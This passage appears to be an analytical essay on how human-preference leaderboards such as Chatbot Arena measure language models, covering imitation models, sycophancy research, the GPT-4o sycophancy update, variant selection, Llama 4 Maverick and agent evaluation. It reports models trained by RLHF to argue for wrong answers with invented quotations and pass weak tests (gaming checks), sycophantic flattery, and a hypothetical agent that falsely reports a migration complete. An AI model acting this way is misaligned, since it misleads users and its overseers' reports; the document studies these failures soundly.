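The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time after the most training. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. Training also raised the share of answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the best imitation model gave a neat list of differences, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

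The drop from 20 to 15 may overstate the loss of knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a chatty model could lose points by adding words to a correct answer. Still, the tests showed no sign of the large improvement that the votes suggested. The researchers also didn't give the crowd workers the programming prompts, because they didn't think the workers could review them reliably.

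Gudibande and colleagues agree with Zhou and colleagues that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining. But if fine-tuning mostly teaches style, and crowd workers reward style, their votes are poor evidence that LIMA was close to GPT-4 in knowledge or accuracy. A model that knows much less than GPT-4 but writes well could still win or tie 43% of comparisons with it, as LIMA did.

LIMA was probably better than the imitation models. People wrote its training answers, and its pretrained model was five times as large as the largest that Gudibande and colleagues used. They found that larger pretrained models did better in both the votes and the tests. To find out how much of LIMA's success came from knowledge, Zhou and colleagues would have needed to give LIMA and its rivals a factual test as well.

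### Training a model to win approval

Training a model on people's approval can also make it more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes mistakes harder to catch. They used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both tasks had answer keys.

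For the reading task, the researchers tried a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because they had found in a pilot that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often:

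| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters weren't careless. They earned more for correct verdicts, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. However, a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The trained model often supported wrong answers with invented quotations or statistics. In one programming example, its solution passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

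Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the earlier paper's training setup. The code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still earn more reward by making its answers sound convincing.

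Chandna and colleagues repeated the training on Arena votes with a newer model, complete passages and a few other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy was close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts had affected about a third of the prompts.

Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real raters also can't check everything. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, but a developer would normally let the assistant read the passage it has to answer questions about. The study is therefore good evidence that hurried people approve many wrong answers when a model has learned to argue for them, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to do this.

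### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT is better evidence that approval can mislead a developer. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear rather than what was true or good for them. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

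The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when the company compared their reactions and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. No one explicitly identified sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

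Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release even if users liked the model. OpenAI also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback early.

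OpenAI gives no figures and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. But when the company decided to release the update, it had favourable results from real users that didn't reveal the problem. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### How people rate sycophantic advice

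Later experiments have measured both what people think of sycophantic advice and how it affects them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

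The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's responses almost half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 participants,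 and also found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to make amends.

These are intentions, and the researchers didn't check whether people later apologized. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and someone who was in the right may benefit from hearing so. A separate experiment with 804 people partly addresses this second problem. Participants took the perspective of invented users whom human readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger.

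Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether more sycophancy always wins more approval. They used instructions to create versions of GPT-5.4-mini ranging from "objective", which put accuracy before agreement, to strongly sycophantic, and compared them with the model given no special instructions. All four versions scored 53 to 54% on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept disputing their answers to another set of questions, the objective version ended with 82% accuracy, the model with no special instructions with 60%, a mildly sycophantic version with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

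Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. Satisfaction was also lowest with the objective version. However, people didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model. The ordinary model already agreed with users often, so more agreement may have made little difference.

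The objective version's low ratings don't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so a pleasant assistant may do no harm on an easy writing task.

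### Better raters and better questions

Gudibande and colleagues recommend using expert raters and difficult prompts. Expertise brings raters' beliefs closer to the truth. A pharmacist, for example, would probably notice the mistake about ibuprofen at once. But experts cost more, and their expertise is limited to their own fields. A pharmacist is no better placed than anyone else to say whether a stranger should apologize to a friend. Experts can also miss errors, as the students did when they approved nearly half of the model's wrong programs after RLHF.

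More time also helps raters judge correctly. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who had no time limit. Tools help less if raters don't know where to look for errors. The students could run the programs they were judging, but raters in the pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, and training had rewarded the model for passing tests like those. Even with unlimited time, a rater can't see what will happen when someone follows an assistant's advice. To judge those results, the rater would have to give feedback again once they were known.

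Hosking and colleagues found that workers gave more weight to the errors they found when they were asked about each kind of error before giving an overall score. These questions don't make the errors easy to find, since the workers who missed so many factual errors had been asked about them. Workers' answers about specific errors also reflected their general impression of the response. They marked responses written for a different prompt as less factual as well as irrelevant, though the facts in them hadn't changed.

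Explicit questions may work better for flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that recognizing flattery may not protect people from it. But measuring sycophancy only requires people to recognize it, so an evaluator could report their sycophancy ratings alongside the votes.

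### Arena's corrections for style and factual errors

Arena has tried to correct the scores instead of changing how people vote. Its style control works much like AlpacaEval's length correction but also covers formatting, so a model gains less from adding headings and lists. Two answers with the same length and format can still differ in how confident or correct they are, as the ibuprofen answers could. Arena also notes that rewarding style isn't always wrong, because good formatting helps people understand an answer.

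The factuality adjustment that Arena introduced in July 2026 checks for errors directly. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and extracts each claim that a web search could verify. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. If the average probability is p_A for one response and p_B for the other, A's result in the factual comparison is

y = logistic((p_A − p_B) / τ)

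where τ controls how strongly a difference counts. A response that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena then looks for the model scores that minimize

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores stable. Each L measures how badly the scores predict one kind of result, and w is the weight on facts, which Arena set at 25%.

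Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes against B but averages 40% in the factual comparisons. If these were the only two models, the combined result would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and A's lead would fall from about 70 points to 35. B would tie with A only if A's factual result fell to 20%.

Arena checked more than two million claims, and about 87% of those in ordinary text comparisons were true. Most of the models people liked best lost points as Arena gave facts more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation across models, so a high rank in the votes was weak evidence that a model was more accurate than its rivals.

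This would help with the ibuprofen question, because a search can show that the combination isn't completely safe. But averaging gives every claim equal weight. A response with nine true claims and one dangerous mistake scores 90%, the same as if the mistake were a wrong date, and scores lower than a response whose only claim is true but useless. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason to keep most of the weight on votes. Visitors also had to switch the adjustment on, so the default ranking didn't include it.

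Arena's adjustment does little about sycophancy in personal advice. A web search can't check a statement like "You did what was right for you", so the method leaves it out, and whether it helps the model's score depends only on people's votes.

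## Whether one preference score can stand for general assistant quality

Even with its factuality adjustment, Arena gives each model a single score, which readers of the leaderboard often take as a measure of the assistant's general quality. Whether that reading is justified is a question of construct validity. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or job satisfaction, and a score has construct validity if there are good grounds for reading it as a measure of the construct it is named after. For example, a typing test measures typing speed well, but calling the result "office ability" would take further evidence, even if good office workers do type faster on average.

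A win rate measures how often certain voters preferred an assistant's answers on certain prompts. Treating it as a measure of general assistant quality is a much bigger claim, and it isn't obvious that general quality is a single thing.

### What general quality would have to include

Someone who asks an assistant about a tax form needs it to state the rules correctly (accuracy) and apply them properly to their figures (reasoning). If they asked for two sentences, they should get two (instruction following). They may also care about the tone. They need the assistant's confidence to match how often it is right (calibration), so that about nine in ten of the statements it calls 90% certain are true. Quality also depends on the fit to the user, because an accountant and a student filing for the first time need different answers to the same question.

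Combining these qualities into a single score means giving each one a weight. When the score comes from votes, the weights depend on what voters notice and care about, not on anyone's deliberate choice. A quality that voters can't check therefore gets little weight, however important it is.

The weight that a single preference score gives to each quality matters when a model improves in some qualities but not others. Models trained to imitate ChatGPT, for example, gained its tone and formatting but not its accuracy. The weights matter much less when two models differ greatly in ability, because the stronger one is usually better in most respects. GPT-4, for instance, was better than LLaMA-13B at nearly everything.

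### Two groups of users and one average

Users can disagree about which assistant is best without anyone making a mistake. Suppose half of the voters on a site are programmers and half want help with letters. Programmers rank three assistants A, B, C, and letter writers rank them C, B, A, with these win rates:

| Contest | Programmers | Letter writers | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 10% | A wins 35% |
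| B against C | B wins 90% | B wins 40% | B wins 65% |
| A against C | A wins 92% | A wins 8% | A wins 50% |

Across all voters, B beats each rival 65% of the time and leads the leaderboard by about 108 points. B would be a sensible compromise for an organization that had to buy one assistant for everybody. But an individual reader who picks B because it ranks first gets their second choice, whichever group they belong to.

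The ranking also depends on how many voters come from each group. If programmers made up 90% of voters, A would beat B 55% of the time and lead the leaderboard, even though no assistant had changed.

Arena's mix of users has shifted in this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the site by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian prompts alone rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model won 20% of its contests in Russian and half of those in all other languages, the growth in Russian prompts would lower its overall win rate from 49.7% to 45.3%, a loss of about 30 points on Arena's rating scale.

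A model that has left the site avoids this loss because its old votes don't change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, where one model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and only 20% on the second. When the mix moved from the first kind to the second and one model dropped out halfway, two of the models finished too high and two too low. The researchers chose win rates that would show the effect, so the simulation doesn't measure its size on Arena. But the conditions for it existed there. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the official list of retired models had 47.

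Arena doesn't rely on the single ranking either. It publishes separate rankings for dozens of categories, and in February 2026 it released Max, which sends each prompt to the model expected to handle it best. According to Arena, Max draws on more than five million votes. Max would have little purpose if the top model in the overall ranking were the best choice for every prompt.

### The case for one score

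Still, the overall score became so influential for good reasons. Arena's prompts are real requests and need no answer key. New prompts also arrive every day, whereas the questions in a fixed test leak onto the internet and into training data.

A broad average is also more useful than forty separate rankings to someone who will use one assistant for varied tasks, such as recipes, emails and the occasional spreadsheet.

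Preference scores have also roughly tracked the general improvement in models. On Showdown, a similar ranking that the data company Scale AI builds from users' votes, Claude Opus 4.1 was 12th in March 2026 and its successor, Opus 4.5, was 3rd. Claude Sonnet 4 was 17th and Sonnet 4.5 was 6th. Newer models didn't always rank higher. GPT-5.2 was two places below GPT-5.1, both with medium reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared third place with a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Still, a reader who used the ranking to tell a current model from one two years older would seldom be wrong.

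Arena protects less well against memorized questions than it appears to. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena sent to models from the AI company Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and about 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of last month's prompts therefore has a fair idea of next month's. Still, about four fifths of the prompts are new, which makes Arena much harder to memorize than a fixed test.

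### Preference scores beside tests of ability

If a preference score measured general quality, making a model better at reasoning should usually raise the score. The Showdown ranking allows a rough check because it lists some models both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. This mode generally helps with mathematics and programming.

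| Model | Rank without thinking | Rank with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 18 |

The thinking version ranked lower in four of the five pairs. Among OpenAI's models, the chat-tuned version of GPT-5.2 tied for first, while GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning was 11th. The differences between neighbouring Claude ranks are small, and some may be noise. Most everyday requests don't need much reasoning, so voters may be right to see no benefit in it. But the chat version's ten-place lead would badly mislead someone choosing an assistant for hard technical work.

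In Arena's own check of claims, factual accuracy was also only weakly related to preference. Singh and colleagues tried to raise a preference score directly and see what else changed. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. The rest of the data covered instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena.

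| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly. If people had voted the way GPT-4o did, the model would have gained about 200 Arena points.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge and no human votes, and so can't show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain from training on Arena data. ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on that data.

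Singh and colleagues call the result overfitting, but their evidence doesn't establish that. MMLU scores also barely change when a raw language model is trained to chat, even though that training is useful. The version trained with 70% Arena data may have become better at the kinds of requests Arena users make. The experiment does show that a preference score can rise a lot without a broader gain in knowledge, so the rise alone is poor evidence of such a gain.

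### Publishing the best of many variants

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people target it. A high Arena rank brings press coverage and customers, so developers have a strong incentive to target it. Until April 2025, few outsiders knew how much the site helped them.

Singh and colleagues collected records of about two million Arena comparisons, and from January to March 2025 they also gathered comparisons from the live site. They tried to identify the owners of anonymous models there by asking the models which company had made them, a method that can misattribute a model. They counted 27 private Meta variants on the main site shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main site. Companies could see the private scores, publish one model and withdraw the rest.

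Even if all the variants were equally good, the best of them would get a flattering score, because some would be lucky in their votes. If each score has a standard error s, the expected score of the best of N equal variants is about

true score + c × s

where c is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With decisive votes against equal opponents, s is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000, so the expected gain from luck is:

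| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues' paper puts the gain much higher, at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that these numbers came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen, and that its own analysis gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is close to the 14 in the table and is a much more believable estimate of the effect of luck alone, though 11 points would still be enough to change the order of several models at the top of the leaderboard.

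The gain from luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model has 3,000 lucky votes at its release and collects 3,000 new ones afterward, the gain halves.

The researchers also tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. That doesn't really conflict with the researchers' point, because the gap is ordinary noise and a company that can choose which copy to publish will publish the one that happened to score higher.

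Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Cohere had judged both good enough to be the final release, based on internal tests. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by chance, so voters probably preferred one version.

LMArena sees nothing wrong with a company picking its highest-scoring variant. Its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* distinguishes luck from real differences between variants, and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good argument if the score measures general quality, but if voters also respond to things unrelated to quality, picking the highest scorer selects for those too.

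How much picking the top-scoring variant selects for quality, and how much for irrelevant appeal, depends on how the variants differ. Suppose that quality and irrelevant appeal vary independently among 27 variants, with standard deviations of 5 and 20 points. The best-scoring variant will then be about 41 points above the average, but only about 2 of those points will be quality. If the standard deviations are swapped, the gain is still 41 points, but about 39 of them are quality. The leaderboard would look the same in both cases. More votes wouldn't help, because the appeal is a real property of the model and doesn't average out.

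The first case is probably closer to what happens late in development, when a company has usually discarded the variants that did badly on its other tests and the remaining ones are similar in ability.

### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Testing many variants also gives a company more data. When Cohere went from one variant on the site to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%. LMArena also chose how often each model appeared. On their busiest days, the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google appeared in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

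A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it.

LMArena disputed part of this account, saying that open models made up 40.9% of the site's activity, not the 8.8% the researchers had implied. Most of that difference depends on whether "open" includes models that only publish their weights. In the revised paper, those models account for 29.7% and models with fully open code and data for 8.9%, or 38.6% in total. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often because users enjoy the site more that way, and that any company could test as many variants as the system had room for. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

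Both sides had something at stake. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its own product. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it also promised that a later version would state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests the old text hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in the period they studied.

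### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for the leaderboard came three weeks before the audit. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) explains that this version was optimized for conversation and wasn't the one the public could download.

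LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, and used many emoticons. It fell from second to fifth place with Arena's style control on. LMArena also tested the standard version, which was in 32nd place by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The difference between the two versions was large, though the fall of 30 places somewhat exaggerates it because scores in the middle of the board are close together. Style control, which corrects for length and formatting, removed only three of those places, so a reader could not have used the corrected ranking to predict how the public version would do. The two versions may have differed in tone, friendliness or something else that voters like and the correction doesn't measure.

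Other tests put the public version in between. On a composite of many capability benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of its release. In a test of understanding long stories, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked next to the experimental version on Arena. The comparison isn't exact, because the long-story test used the public version. But Arena could not have revealed this weakness in either version, because it limited prompts to 12,000 characters, around four pages of text.

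A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that it had trained on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made the customization clearer, though LMArena's rules hadn't explicitly forbidden what Meta did. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

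The programmer Simon Willison told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it. This is a simpler problem than a lack of construct validity, because the score belonged to a different product from the one Meta released. But the experimental version did reach second place on votes from real users. If Meta had released that version, its score would have been accurate, but readers would still have been wrong to conclude that it was the second-best assistant in general.

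### What Arena changed

In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to mark retired models and label some scores as provisional. By September 2025, it was marking scores as preliminary for models it had first tested anonymously, until they received enough new votes after release (LMArena, 2025). It still showed models more often if they scored well. Under the April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), all public models usually have the same chance of appearing, with exceptions such as new and leading models.

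The rules that most directly address the Maverick case apply to models that a company offers on Arena before their official release. The company must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, keeps this rule.

Arena did not adopt the change that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, a ban on withdrawing scores. They had also asked for a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. Companies may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its score is final. Willison complained in 2025 that LMArena's first response did not address this point, and that letting companies pick the winner from dozens of hidden entries encourages them to game the system.

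The preliminary label addresses lucky votes, because new votes replace them, but it does not address choosing variants for their appeal to voters. Publishing the number of variants tested for each score would be an easy improvement, since readers could at least tell a first attempt from the best of 27.

### Evidence that would justify the broader reading

Economists who study the value of clean rivers or quiet streets have long faced a similar problem. They ask people how they would vote on a policy that costs a certain amount, and no market price exists to check the answers against. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, propose using the economists' tests of such surveys to evaluate language models. The same tests can be applied to a preference score:

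| Kind of evidence | What it would mean for a preference score |
|---|---|
| Content validity | The prompts and voters cover what people use assistants for |
| Theoretical validity | The score falls when answers get worse and ignores changes that shouldn't matter |
| Convergent validity | Other measures of general quality give a similar ranking |
| Criterion validity | The score predicts something closer to the truth, such as whether users solved their problem |

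Arena does fairly well on the first of these for short requests but badly for long documents. The third holds for models far apart in ability, but the Showdown ranks and factuality scores suggest it weakens among models of similar ability.

Theoretical validity is the easiest kind to test, but hardly anyone has tested it properly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that studies of bias in model judges only change something irrelevant, such as the formatting, and check whether the verdict stays the same. A judge that always gives the same verdict would get a perfect score. A proper test would also make the smallest possible change to something that matters and check whether the verdict changes.

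Chen and colleagues asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, then tested them with harmless edits and with edits meant to make a claim go too far. Some of the latter made a claim cover more cases, such as by extending a result from one river basin to all of them. Others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". Three people independently checked whether 288 of these edits really made a claim go too far, and 246 passed. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go too far. They changed it after 44.5% of the edits that extended a claim to a new field and 21% of those that removed a hedge.

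These judges would do very well on a test that measured only bias. The 31.9% depends partly on the researchers' cut-off, which required at least 90% of verdicts to stay the same after harmless edits. A looser setting would have caught more of the real changes. The study also covers only hedging, which is a narrow quality but matters a great deal for calibration. A score built on such judges would give an assistant little credit for being suitably unsure.

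The same researchers built a simple predictor that used only the surface form of two answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Agreement with those votes therefore can't show whether a judge has read for content. The result doesn't prove that people voted on form, because the better models on MT-Bench also wrote longer and tidier answers.

Someone defending an Arena score as a measure of general quality could apply a two-sided test, checking that the score falls when answers get worse and holds steady when only their formatting changes. For the first side, they could plant one factual error in each of a model's answers and put the answers back into comparisons with real voters, then do the same with a broken instruction or an unjustified "certainly". The drop in score after each change would show how much weight voters give to that quality. For the second side, they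 could change the headings, keep the content the same, and see whether the score moves. The test doesn't require agreement on a single definition of quality, because each drop can be interpreted separately.

Passing tests of coherence would not prove the score right. Alexander and Kling had six models advise an invented household on how to vote on a yearly tax for cleaner water. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra recommended yes less often as the tax rose, and they passed every test of economic theory that the researchers could score. Yet the amounts they gave for what the household should pay averaged about four and six times what people in the original survey were willing to pay. The survey figures may not be right, but the coherence of the models' answers doesn't show which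 figures are.

Evidence of criterion validity would be more conclusive, but it is the hardest to obtain. Alexander and Kling couldn't test it because a model never pays the tax. They suggest that the nearest equivalent for a language model is whether its actions match what it says.

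## What comparing replies leaves out about agents that act over many steps

An evaluator has to let a model act to find out whether its actions match what it says. In the LIMA study, the models only wrote text. Many people now use models as agents, which take many steps towards a goal with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. Arena (2026) counted about 160,000 tasks and two million tool calls in one week shortly before it published its first agent leaderboard in June 2026. Sessions averaged about 16.5 calls.

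Work of this kind is persistent action, in which each step changes the situation for the next and some changes are irreversible. Suppose someone asks an agent to move 4,000 customer records from an old database to a new one and then delete the old one. The agent exports the records, converts them to the new format, imports them, deletes the original and reports that all 4,000 have moved. But the conversion has dropped every foreign phone number. The later commands all run without an error, and the deletion makes permanent a mistake that would have taken a minute to fix. A judge who compared the agent's final message with a rival's would not find out that the phone numbers were missing.

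### How small errors add up

Even a very reliable model can fail at long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Comparing single steps would barely distinguish a model that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 99.9% right. Suppose a perfect judge compares the two models one step at a time and calls a tie whenever both are right or both are wrong. If ties count as half a win, the better model wins 50.45% of the time, a lead of about 3 points on Arena's scale. If the same judge compared whole tasks of 100 steps, all of which had to be right, the better model would win 77% of the time and lead by about 210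 points.

Real tasks don't meet the formula's assumptions, partly because errors tend to cluster in difficult tasks. If the model made no errors in half of all tasks and got 98% of steps right in the other half, its average would still be 99%, but it would finish 57% of the 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

Agents also recover from many of their errors. A command with a typing mistake usually produces an error message, and the agent tries again. If e is the error rate per step and the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired error is

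(1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors finishes 90% of 100-step tasks, the same share as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. But it can't repair an error on an irreversible step. If five of the hundred steps are irreversible, it finishes 86% of tasks, and those five steps cause about a third of the failures.

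Other errors make later ones more likely. An agent that has confused the test copy of a database with the live one may make twenty further changes in the wrong place, each consistent with the last. So 37% is not a forecast for any particular agent. But comparing single replies can at best give some information about e, and it gives none about r, which may matter just as much.

### Situations that the agent created

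Reliability per step also depends on the situations in which the model has to act. In a preference evaluation, people write the prompts, and most answers don't build on earlier work by the model. An agent forty steps into a task has to deal with files it has renamed, notes it has written to itself and error messages from its own commands. A preference evaluation roughly measures a model's average chance of taking a good next step in situations that users create. Two models with the same average can still differ a great deal in how reliably they handle situations they have created themselves, and success at a long task depends on that reliability.

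LIMA's failures in live conversation were a mild case of this. Each turn followed from the model's own earlier answers, but the model used no tools, and the worst result was a bad conversation.

When an agent has tools, the same weakness can have effects outside the conversation. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes agents that ran around the clock in February 2026 with their own email accounts. The researchers told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It answered the same messages again and again, because nobody had specified when to stop. A judge who saw only one of those replies, with the message it answered, might well have approved of it, because the repetition is visible only in the sequence. The researchers first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking what it had answered, and eventually restricted it to unread emails.

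### How Arena compares agents without votes

Comparing two agents by vote would mean running both on the same job. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, the median task took the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, about an hour and cost $33. Some sessions go on for hundreds of turns. After the first few turns, the two agents would have built different things, so a correction meant for one would not apply to the other.

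Arena therefore dropped pairwise votes when it launched its agent leaderboard on 4 June 2026. Each session now goes to one model, the orchestrator, which decides which tools to call. The site picks this model at random and doesn't name it to the user.

The random choice makes the comparison between models much fairer. If users chose for themselves, people with the hardest problems might pick the strongest model, and its results would look worse than they should. With random assignment, every model gets much the same mix of users and tasks on average. For a given signal Y, such as whether the user confirmed that the task succeeded, Arena estimates the effect of model m as

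effect of m = E[Y | the session gets m] − E[Y | the session gets a model drawn at random]

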